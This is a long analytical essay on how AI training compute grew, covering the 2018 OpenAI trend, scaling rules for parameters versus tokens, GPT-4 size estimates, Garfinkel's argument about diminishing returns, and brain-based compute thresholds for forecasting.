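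From the first GPT to GPT-3, training compute grew about 3,800-fold in just under two years, which is 11.9 doublings, or one every two months. The first 10.9 doublings only brought language models up to AlphaGo Zero's level, and the last one set a new record. In the product above, the share rose from 1/1,900 to 1 while the record doubled.

The 2018 trend overestimates GPT-3's training compute 280-fold when extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero but underestimates it when extrapolated from the first GPT. Doubling every 3.4 months from the first GPT gives about 120 petaflop/s-days by May 2020, which is 30 times too small. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast record training runs would grow would still have needed to know what fraction of the record compute language models would use.

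The gap also supports a more modest argument, which doesn't need the trend to continue. In mid-2018, a developer willing to spend on language what DeepMind had spent on Go could have trained a language model with 1,900 times the compute of the first GPT. That would have set no record. It would also have been affordable, because DeepMind had already paid for a run of that size. So the premises about cost and continued growth, which cause so much trouble for the full argument, are hardly needed to show that much larger language models were possible. (How much larger the model itself would be is a separate matter. Meena used nearly three times as much compute as T5 but had a quarter of its parameters.)

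The argument from unused room doesn't establish when language models would grow, because developers could have left the gap open for ten years. It also stops applying once language models hold the record for training compute, because they can then grow only by raising that record.

### Moving compute from games to language

A comparison with AlphaGo Zero may exaggerate how much room language models had to grow, because practice games took nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Without them, it used perhaps 20 times as much as the first GPT. Epoch AI's hardware table gives 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero, or 1.3 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI's analysis implies about 420 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI's figure presumably leaves out the practice games, and without them AlphaZero used almost the same amount of compute as the first GPT.

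Some of the hardware behind the trend also could not have trained a language model. AlphaZero generated its games on chips that Google had designed to run networks that were already trained.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, is a better comparison. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that its training had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take 50, by the time it played the world champions in April 2019. This figure covers only the GPUs that adjusted the network, not the machines that played the games, which did most of the project's computing. It is therefore close to what "training compute" means for a language model, though the paper advises taking it "with a large grain of salt" because OpenAI changed and restarted the run often.

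Two months before that match, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which took only tens of petaflop/s-days to train. The company was therefore putting roughly ten to forty times as much training compute into a video game as into its best language model. A year later, GPT-3 used at least 40 times as much compute as GPT-2 but less than five times as much as OpenAI Five. GPT-3 was an enormous leap for OpenAI's language research, but a fairly ordinary step up from the company's largest previous training run.

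Training language models with more compute still took engineering as well as a decision. Google trained Meena for 30 days, the same time OpenAI had spent training the first GPT, but used 1,024 chips instead of eight, and each chip did nearly eleven times as much useful work per second. These two factors account for the 1,350-fold difference in training compute. GPT-3 ran on 10,000 GPUs for about 15 days, at only a fifth of their peak speed. It was also too big for a single GPU, so OpenAI had to divide the network among many chips. Language researchers solved these problems within two years of the first GPT, which suggests that the obstacles were real but that nobody had had much reason to remove them before.

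### Tenfold a year, then fivefold

If language models were catching up with a slower-moving record, their growth should have slowed once they reached it. Epoch AI tested this in 2024 on models published since the transformer that were among the ten largest language models when they appeared. A single straight line on a logarithmic chart gives growth of about tenfold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 8 to 12.

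A line with a bend fits better. The best fit puts the bend in June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, with growth of about fivefold a year afterward. The tenfold figure averages over both periods, so growth before the bend must have been faster than that. As a rough guide, the table above shows growth of nearly seventyfold a year from the first GPT to GPT-3, but this overstates the growth of the field because it follows one company's models from an unusually low start.

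The bend could fall anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021, and later growth could be anywhere from threefold to sevenfold a year. The slowdown itself is fairly secure for the largest models, because the bent line fit better in 98% of the samples when Epoch AI resampled the data. The slowdown doesn't show up clearly when all notable language models are included, as one would expect if the record was limiting only the largest models while smaller ones still had room to grow.

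Epoch AI's figures for individual companies fit the same account. The training compute of OpenAI's largest models of any kind grew about fivefold a year from August 2017 to May 2024, with a wide interval of threefold to tenfold. That is about half the rate for the largest language models. But OpenAI's early large runs included its Dota systems, so its overall growth rate reflects less catching up.

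Extending the early tenfold annual growth of language models from GPT-3 would have given a misleading forecast of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by March 2023, nine times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. From 2020 on, forecasting the compute of the largest language models required forecasting the record for training compute across all AI models.

### Room in every field

One objection to the argument from unused room is that it applies equally well to almost every field of AI. By OpenAI's 2018 figures, AlphaGo Zero had used about 16,000 times as much compute as ResNet, a leading image classifier of 2015, and about 6,000 times as much as the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2. Both gaps are bigger than the one between AlphaGo Zero and the first GPT. Even compared with the image classifier Xception, AlphaGo Zero had used 370 times as much. If room alone determined which field would grow, speech recognition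 would have been at least as likely to grow as language modelling.

Several of these gaps persisted. According to Epoch AI's hardware table, Google's image classifier ViT-G/14 of June 2021 used 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just over a third of what AlphaGo Zero had used nearly four years earlier. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Meena was the next at a similar scale, and GPT-3 followed a few months later. The list includes no later game-playing systems. Of the 81 models, 69 are language models and another five combine language with vision.

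The search probably favoured language somewhat. Rahman and colleagues found candidates partly through chatbot leaderboards and search terms such as "chatbot". They also had to leave out models whose compute they could not estimate, and a larger share of those were image, video and robotics systems. But only a very large bias could overturn a majority of 85%.

So the trend in record runs could not show which field would fill the gap. That required evidence that language would be worth the compute, and some was available within a month of OpenAI's chart. The first GPT learned from ordinary text and then needed only brief further training for each task. It beat the best previous results on 12 of the 15 measures that OpenAI reported, including tests of commonsense reasoning. OpenAI also observed that as the model got better at predicting text, it tended to get better at the tasks.

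Language also had an advantage in data. Most image classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled, and labels are expensive. A language model can learn from unlabelled text, so its developer can scale up training without paying for more labels. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the first GPT that unsupervised learning (learning without labels) "scales well with current trends of increasing compute" and with the supply of raw data. Facebook had used hashtags in place of manual labels for billions of pictures, but the gains from that approach had begun to shrink.

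*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the February 2019 paper on GPT-2, included a kind of chart that OpenAI's compute analysis had lacked. It plots performance against model size for reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering, tasks the models had not been specifically trained for. A developer deciding where to use a thousand times more compute could learn more from that chart than from any trend in the compute used in record training runs.

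### Whether anyone made the argument before GPT-3

By June 2018, OpenAI had published the training compute of both AlphaGo Zero and the first GPT. Readers could take the first figure off the chart released in May, and the second was in the June announcement of GPT. No known text from before GPT-3 divides one by the other and concludes that the training compute of language models could grow about two-thousandfold without setting a new record.

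OpenAI came close to arguing that the growth would reach language models. In its May post, it wrote of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero that "many other applications at this scale are now algorithmically possible", which is the general form of the argument, but it didn't mention language. It came closer in its announcement of the first GPT, where it inferred from its modest hardware and small training set that there was "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data. But it compared GPT's compute only with what its own equipment could provide. A reader could tell that OpenAI might use more than eight GPUs, though not that the largest runs elsewhere were already three orders of magnitude bigger.

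Carey's July 2018 projection for AI Impacts started from AlphaGo Zero and doesn't mention language models. In March 2019, a forum commenter tried to predict what GPT-3 would be like, and later graded the attempt in *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*. The commenter correctly forecast between 100 billion and a trillion parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion) but wrote "No idea" for training compute, so it was possible to predict GPT-3's size without reasoning from compute.

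People at OpenAI may have made the comparison privately. Dario Amodei, who wrote the 2018 analysis with Danny Hernandez, also designed and led the GPT-3 research, so he must have known both numbers. But the list of contributions in Brown and colleagues' paper suggests different reasoning. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model should show continued gains, and describes Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up such models. Kaplan and McCandlish based their published case on how performance had improved with scale, not on a comparison with a Go program.

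## How many parameters a given amount of compute implies

Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not determine a language model's size, because by the rule of six, compute fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models trained with the same compute budget. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Someone who had predicted their compute exactly could still have been wrong about their size by a factor of four.

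### Two rules for dividing the compute

Estimating a model's size from its training compute requires a rule for how developers will divide that compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues published one in January 2020. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and worked out which size gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. A model that is too small soon stops improving, however much text it gets, and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough text. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.27. Larger models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached.

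In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at a more even division after training over 400 models. One of their three methods fits a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. For a fixed compute C, D equals C/(6N), and the loss is lowest when:

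N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If the returns to parameters and to tokens diminish at the same rate, α equals β, and the best number of each grows as the square root of compute. The fit gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. The other two methods, which took the best model size for each compute budget directly from the training runs, gave 0.50 and 0.49 for parameters.

Here is what each rule implies if compute rises a thousandfold, which takes just under three years at OpenAI's 2018 rate:

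| Division of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All of it into size | 1,000 times | unchanged |
| Kaplan and colleagues (exponent 0.73) | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (exponent 0.5) | 32 times | 32 times |

The gap between the two published rules widens as the extrapolation gets longer. For a millionfold rise in compute, one implies 24,000 times as many parameters and the other 1,000 times as many.

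Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and the final model is best if this schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so they took their results for short training from partway through longer schedules. This made short training look worse than it was and, Hoffmann and colleagues argue, contributed to the conclusion that the number of parameters should grow faster than the amount of text. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

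Later work has mostly supported growing parameters and training tokens at roughly the same rate as compute increases. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 results, notes that other researchers also found roughly equal growth, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the quality of the text. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

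Even a correct rule for the best model size predicts actual sizes only loosely, because models somewhat larger or smaller need little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

Neither rule was public when OpenAI published its trend in May 2018, when AI Impacts extended it that July, or when OpenAI added older systems to it in November 2019. The closest earlier work was by Hestness and colleagues in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues say that work found data should grow faster than model size, whereas they found the opposite. A careful reader in 2018 could have expected a thousandfold rise in compute to mean anywhere from a few dozen to a thousand times as many parameters.

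The same uncertainty affects the argument that language models had room to grow because other AI systems had already used far more compute. AlphaGo Zero used 1,900 times as much compute as the first GPT, which had 117 million parameters. Scaling the first GPT up to AlphaGo Zero's compute gives about 29 billion parameters if parameter count grows as compute to the power 0.73, and 5 billion if the exponent is 0.5. Google's Meena used about 70% of AlphaGo Zero's compute and had 2.6 billion parameters.

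### Extrapolating parameter counts directly

A forecaster could also ignore compute and extrapolate from the sizes of earlier language models. Brown and colleagues list the sizes leading up to GPT-3: 100 million parameters (the first GPT), 300 million (BERT), 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 8 billion (a model from Nvidia), 11 billion (T5) and 17 billion (Microsoft's Turing-NLG, in February 2020). That is a 170-fold rise in 20 months, or a doubling every 2.7 months.

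This series had advantages over OpenAI's compute chart because it covered language models, was already in parameters, and used counts the developers had published rather than estimates. But the series did not exist when OpenAI published its chart, because the first GPT came out a month later. By the November 2019 addendum, five of the six counts were available.

Extrapolating from the series worked well over short periods. Extending the line from the first GPT through GPT-2 by another 15 months gives 180 to 240 billion parameters for May 2020, depending on whether the first GPT is counted as 117 million or rounded to 100 million. GPT-3, which came out that month, has 175 billion. But two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and extending the full series up to Turing-NLG gives only 37 billion for the same month.

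Over longer periods, nearly everything depends on where the series starts. Brown and colleagues also mention two earlier models that their list of steps leaves out. One is the original transformer, which had 213 million parameters and so was larger than the first GPT. The other is a 2016 language model of an older design, with over a billion. Each makes a possible starting point for a line to Turing-NLG:

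| Starting model | Parameters | Doubling time to February 2020 | Extrapolated to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (February 2016) | about 1 billion | 12 months | 150 billion |
| Original transformer (June 2017) | 213 million | 5 months | 2.7 trillion |
| First GPT (June 2018) | 100 million | 2.7 months | 230 trillion |

The forecasts for the month of GPT-4's release differ by a factor of 1,500. The forecast based on the original transformer looks the most sensible in hindsight, but a forecaster in early 2020 had no strong reason to prefer it.

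The list also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Brown and colleagues note that researchers had already built sparse models with 100 billion parameters, so GPT-3 had less than twice as many parameters as those models.

A bigger problem is that training a model with more parameters takes more compute. The parameter counts on the list grow about 22-fold a year from the first GPT to Turing-NLG, a rate language models could sustain only while their training compute was catching up with AlphaGo Zero's. After that, compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year. For dense models to keep growing 22-fold, developers would have had to cut the training text each year to less than a quarter of the previous year's amount. Extending the series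 beyond 2020 therefore required a forecast of compute.

### A GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3

In January 2022, two months before Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule, Lohn and Musser estimated for CSET what it would take to train GPT-4. They defined GPT-4 as a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters, and calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. The size was an assumption, and only the compute was a result. It matches Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best size, in which C is in petaflop/s-days:

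parameters = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

Solving this for 17.5 trillion parameters gives a C of about 450,000. By the rule of six, that is enough compute to train on only about 370 billion tokens, so this GPT-4 would have been trained on hardly more text than GPT-3.

A hundredfold increase did not seem excessive at the time, since GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, expected a much larger one. In 2021, Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* quoted him as saying, based on conversations with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later contradicted this.

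OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023, so the available figures are unconfirmed. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) gives details leaked from their report: about 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens, and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. An earlier rumour of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each gives nearly the same total. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive mentioned a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" that many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). However, Thompson (2023) quotes a Semafor report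 of 1 trillion. Several of these accounts may share a source.

Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 makes it possible to check the projection, and also to see what each rule would have given for the right amount of compute:

| | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's projection | at least 450,000 | 17.5 trillion | 0.37 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues' formula | 230,000 | 11 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
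| 20 tokens per parameter | 230,000 | 0.4 trillion | 8 trillion |
| GPT-4, from unconfirmed reports | 230,000 | 1.8 trillion (at least 0.22 trillion per token) | 13 trillion |

Lohn and Musser's projected compute was too high by a factor of two, which is very good for a projection of this kind. But the model size they assumed was about ten times the reported total, and nearly eighty times the parameters in the two experts that process each token. The reported sizes fit Epoch AI's compute estimate, since 6 × 222 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI may have relied on the same leak.

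Even with the correct compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives six times GPT-4's reported total number of parameters. A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a much closer estimate, within a factor of two of the number of parameters GPT-4 reportedly uses per token. At that ratio, a dense model with 17.5 trillion parameters would need about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train, more than 900 times Lohn and Musser's minimum.

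Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their rule would fail at about this scale, because it adds training text so slowly as compute grows that it eventually predicts a lower loss than that amount of text should allow. They estimated this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Lohn and Musser's projection used 45 times that much compute. They noted in an endnote that the equations did not apply to sparse models, which can have more parameters for the same compute. GPT-4 was reportedly such a model.

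### Serving costs, sparse models and reinforcement learning

Both published rules give the model size that minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, ignoring the compute needed to run the finished model. Running a model on a token takes a third of the compute that training on it does, so once a dense model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it. A developer who expects many users is therefore better off training a smaller model on more text than the 2022 rule suggests.

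Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that demand after GPT-4's release had pushed developers to build smaller models. From their speed and price, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, both far fewer than GPT-4. These estimates are rough, and the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Meta's Llama models provide firmer evidence because their sizes are public. Llama 3 70B took more compute to train than Llama 2 70B but is the same size. Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

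Sparse models can have more parameters for a given amount of compute, because a developer can add experts without adding much compute per token. They also respond faster than dense models of the same size, because a chip must read every parameter it uses from memory for each token it generates. Patel and Wong calculated that a dense trillion-parameter model would be too slow for a live assistant even on eight H100s. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion per token, and the rule of six applies to the smaller number.

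Reinforcement learning adds compute that the rule leaves out. The model attempts problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts takes compute, much as AlphaGo Zero's practice games did, and the developer can generate more of them without adding parameters. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and scaled up its post-training, partly because the experiments this required take more time and compute on larger models.

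The consultancy Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models grew more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2021 but have grown only about 5% a year since, according to BizTechReports (2026). The estimate is uncertain because many leading developers no longer publish these counts. But compute has grown so much faster that, even if Omdia's rate is far too low, most of the increase has gone into something other than more parameters.

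## What growth in compute says about growth in ability

In 2018, OpenAI saw the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It thought the compute used to train a single model was the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are", but acknowledged that massive compute "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

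### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

In December 2018, AI Impacts published a guest post that drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chart. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People already know how far AI has come since 2012.
2. The compute behind that progress grew much faster than they had thought.
3. So each increase in compute bought less progress than they had thought.
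4. Growth that fast can't last, because it soon becomes unaffordable.
5. If compute is a main driver of progress, progress will therefore slow fairly soon, and AI will be less advanced by then than people expected.

The effect could be large. Suppose someone had assumed that the biggest training runs were keeping pace with Moore's law, which would mean sevenfold growth over OpenAI's period, or 2.8 doublings. OpenAI measured 300,000-fold growth, or 18.2 doublings. If AI is no better than this person already believed, each doubling bought only about 15% of the improvement they had credited it with. If growth in compute then falls back to Moore's law, progress from compute falls to about a seventh of its former pace. (This assumes that every doubling adds the same amount of ability.)

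The slowdown follows only if compute is a main driver of progress. Someone who attributes most progress to better algorithms can accept that compute contributed little and still expect progress to continue. But OpenAI's optimistic reading also depends on compute being important, so Garfinkel was entitled to assume that it is.

Garfinkel thought the pessimistic reading should be the default, because people nearly always read fast-growing inputs that way in other sciences. Spending on drug research, for example, has grown exponentially and the tools have improved, yet progress in developing new drugs has only been steady. The pharmaceutical industry worries about this pattern, which it calls Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards). Garfinkel argued that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give clear reasons.

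Chip-making has also had falling returns. Hernandez and Brown quote an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips still improved exponentially for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. Falling returns slow progress only once the input stops growing fast enough to make up for them, so the argument depends heavily on how sharply growth in compute slows.

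Garfinkel added that OpenAI's data describe only the best-funded projects. The data are clearly relevant if progress depends on what the single best-equipped team can do, but they give relatively little reason for optimism or pessimism about the future if it depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

### How well anyone could observe ability

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from April 2019, challenges the first premise. It proposes the formula capability = compute × algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, the estimate of capability or algorithms has to change. Garfinkel holds capability fixed and lowers his estimate of how good the algorithms are. But if people can observe capability only roughly, they could instead conclude that AI is more capable than they had realised.

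This reply weakens Garfinkel's argument but doesn't reverse it. Uncertainty about how capable AI is makes an upward revision possible, but gives no reason to expect one. Even according to the post, the right default is probably to lower the estimate of how good the algorithms are. A commenter also objected that the formula confuses levels with rates, because the ability added by each extra unit of compute is weak evidence of how good the algorithms are now.

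Another commenter, who forecast AI by extrapolating research progress, said Garfinkel's argument most affects people who had done the same without knowing how fast compute was growing. They had unknowingly assumed that this growth would continue, so they should now expect advanced AI later. People who based their forecasts on hardware have less reason to change them.

The reply was right that observers in 2019 had no good measure of ability. In the comments, the post's author admits judging progress mostly by how impressive major papers seem, and says that GPT-2 was much more impressive than AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. By the corrected estimate of AlphaStar's compute, GPT-2 used about a thirtieth as much. Someone with different tastes could have found AlphaStar more impressive and drawn a different conclusion about how compute affects ability.

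### Comparing training runs with brains

A different reply doesn't require measuring returns. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to match people, we can instead ask when training runs will reach that amount. Garfinkel anticipated this argument and thought it needed three things: an estimate of the threshold that doesn't rely on current returns, a forecast that compute will reach the threshold before its growth ends, and a reason to think that this much compute is nearly sufficient to match people. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would mainly bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five.

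Carey had already tried several thresholds in the July 2018 post for AI Impacts. The first is the computation in a human childhood. If an AI learns as efficiently as a person, with similar built-in knowledge and data, then enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years should let it learn what an 18-year-old can do. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the brain's computing power, and their median was 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Eighteen years is 6,570 days, so the threshold is about 6.6 million petaflop/s-days. On OpenAI's trend, a training run would reach it within three and a half years.

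The brain estimates ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at the low figure by comparing the retina with machine-vision software. The high figure is for simulating the brain's chemistry in detail. Even if compute grew fivefold a year, it would take more than 16 years to get from the low figure to the high one.

*On AI and Compute* prefers the lower estimates because they reflect the useful computation a brain does, not the computation needed to simulate one physically. It suggests starting from Moravec's figure and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 10^16. A more thorough investigation, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), supports going lower than Carey's median. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than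 not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. These figures are for running a system that already has the right software, and Carlsmith warned that training one takes far more computation.

Here are the childhood thresholds that these estimates imply, with a training run that had passed each one:

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Eighteen years of it (petaflop/s-days) | Passed by |
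|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | 200 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 6,600 | The largest runs by early 2022 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 66,000 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| 10^18 (median used by Carey) | 6.6 million | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith, probably more than needed) | 6.6 billion | None |
| 10^25 (detailed chemistry) | 7 × 10^13 | None |

AlphaGo Zero used nine times the compute of a childhood by Moravec's estimate, but it could only play Go. Either the estimate is too low, or that much compute is far from enough without the right algorithm and data. Both explanations count against using the threshold as a forecast. Training runs also reached the median threshold almost five years later than Carey projected. *On AI and Compute* was more accurate about timing. It projected that a run would reach the 18-year threshold within five years even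 if growth slowed, and by its preferred estimate GPT-4 did so in four.

Carey's second threshold allows for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. A person would need 285 years to play that many at an hour each, so this threshold is 16 times the childhood one. By the median brain estimate, it is about 100 million petaflop/s-days, nearly nine times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Carey could not tell whether this was too high or too low. It could be too low because general intelligence should take more examples than Go. It could be too high because AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, while the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, needed about a tenth as many.

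The third threshold is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of the brain. Carey took his figures from earlier work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which assumed 10^25 neurons simulated for a billion years, at between one and 10^10 operations per second each. That gives 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days. Even the low figure is about 300 trillion times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Carey thought this threshold too demanding, because evolution had to discover its learning algorithm by trial and error, whereas people can give an AI most of it with almost no computation.

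A commenter on *On AI and Compute* thought this understated how much compute developers use, because they also search for good designs and settings, and that search can use more compute than the training run that follows. It is hard to know in advance how far human foresight can shorten the search. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI's search uses several times as much compute as its final training runs, but far less than evolution required.

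Carey also suggested a test that requires no brain estimate, which is to ask whether general AI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought it was further away should have expected it to take more than six years. The test is no more precise than a reader's sense of how far AI had come, and Garfinkel and *On AI and Compute* disagreed about how far that was.

### Getting the same result with less compute

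Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's analysis, was cautious about it two years later. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said it had shown that compute was easy to measure and worth attention, but had not made clear whether compute was more important than data or algorithms. The analysis also helped researchers judge whether a new system was better because of a new idea or mostly because it was bigger.

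Hernandez considered the trend "a modest update towards more progress". Hernandez accepted Garfinkel's central point that progress would slow if the trend had been driving it and then ended, but still leaned towards expecting more progress, mainly because added compute might cross a threshold. Hernandez argued that human brains look mostly like chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, so a tenfold increase in compute could occasionally make a very large difference. Hernandez acknowledged that people dispute the comparison and that the conclusion depends a lot on prior beliefs.

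Arden Koehler, the interviewer, asked whether progress was merely linear despite exponential inputs, as in drug research. Hernandez replied that this depends on the units. The economic value of neural networks seemed to be growing exponentially, from almost nothing around 2010. But if researchers compared pairs of results and judged which was more impressive, Hernandez thought they might well find a constant rate of progress.

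By then Hernandez had also measured another input, algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. EfficientNet, which needed the least compute, took 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass. Moore's law would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over that period.

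Hernandez and Brown found faster improvement in translation and game playing. The transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute three years later. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with about eight times less after one year, though that gain came from a single team. The exact figures are sensitive to how training is counted. AlexNet gets within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those passes reduces the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. On the other hand, the method doesn't count the progress involved in doing something for the first time. Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply scaling up DQN, the Atari-playing program, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

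"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplies the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute". This is roughly how much more compute developers would have needed to reach 2018's results by scaling up 2012's methods. The paper describes this calculation as more speculative than the rest of its analysis, since it applies a gain measured in image recognition to the whole field.

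Gains in algorithmic efficiency affect Garfinkel's argument in two opposite ways. They make past returns look worse, because more effective compute went into the same progress. But they also make the coming slowdown milder, because algorithms can keep improving after budgets stop growing. If compute grows at the Moore's law rate and efficiency at the AlexNet rate, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year, compared with 19-fold during OpenAI's trend. On a logarithmic scale, the pace of growth falls to about 30% of what it was, whereas for compute alone it falls to about a seventh. If efficiency instead improves at the rate measured in translation since 2014, the pace falls to about 45%.

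### Slower growth, better language models

Growth in record training compute slowed around 2018, as Garfinkel expected, but the progress of language models did not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists estimates of training compute alongside time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

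| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon | Compute relative to the previous model | Horizon relative to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9 seconds | 160 times | 4 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 minutes | 68 times | 36 times |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 times | 26 times |

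The early horizons are very rough, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute could be three times too high or too low. Even so, the gain in ability that came with each increase in compute changed greatly. Someone who had seen only the first two rows could have agreed with Garfinkel that more compute added little ability. In the last row, a threefold increase in compute came with almost as large a gain as the earlier 68-fold increase.

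Garfinkel's inference was wrong for language models partly because it relied on the record for training compute. Until GPT-3, language models were catching up with that record, so their compute grew far faster than it did. Garfinkel had warned, in a caveat about typical budgets, that the largest projects might be a poor guide to the rest of the field. In this case, relying on them made the outlook seem too pessimistic.

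Compute growth also slowed much less than a return to Moore's law would have meant, and better algorithms seem to have made up for most of the slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that gives 17.5-fold growth a year, close to the 19-fold for OpenAI's original period. The comparison is loose because the efficiency figure for the earlier period comes from image classifiers. Estimates for language models also vary widely. In one version of its analysis, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports that the compute later models need to reach a given ability falls 44-fold a year.

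### Constant growth in compute, faster growth in ability

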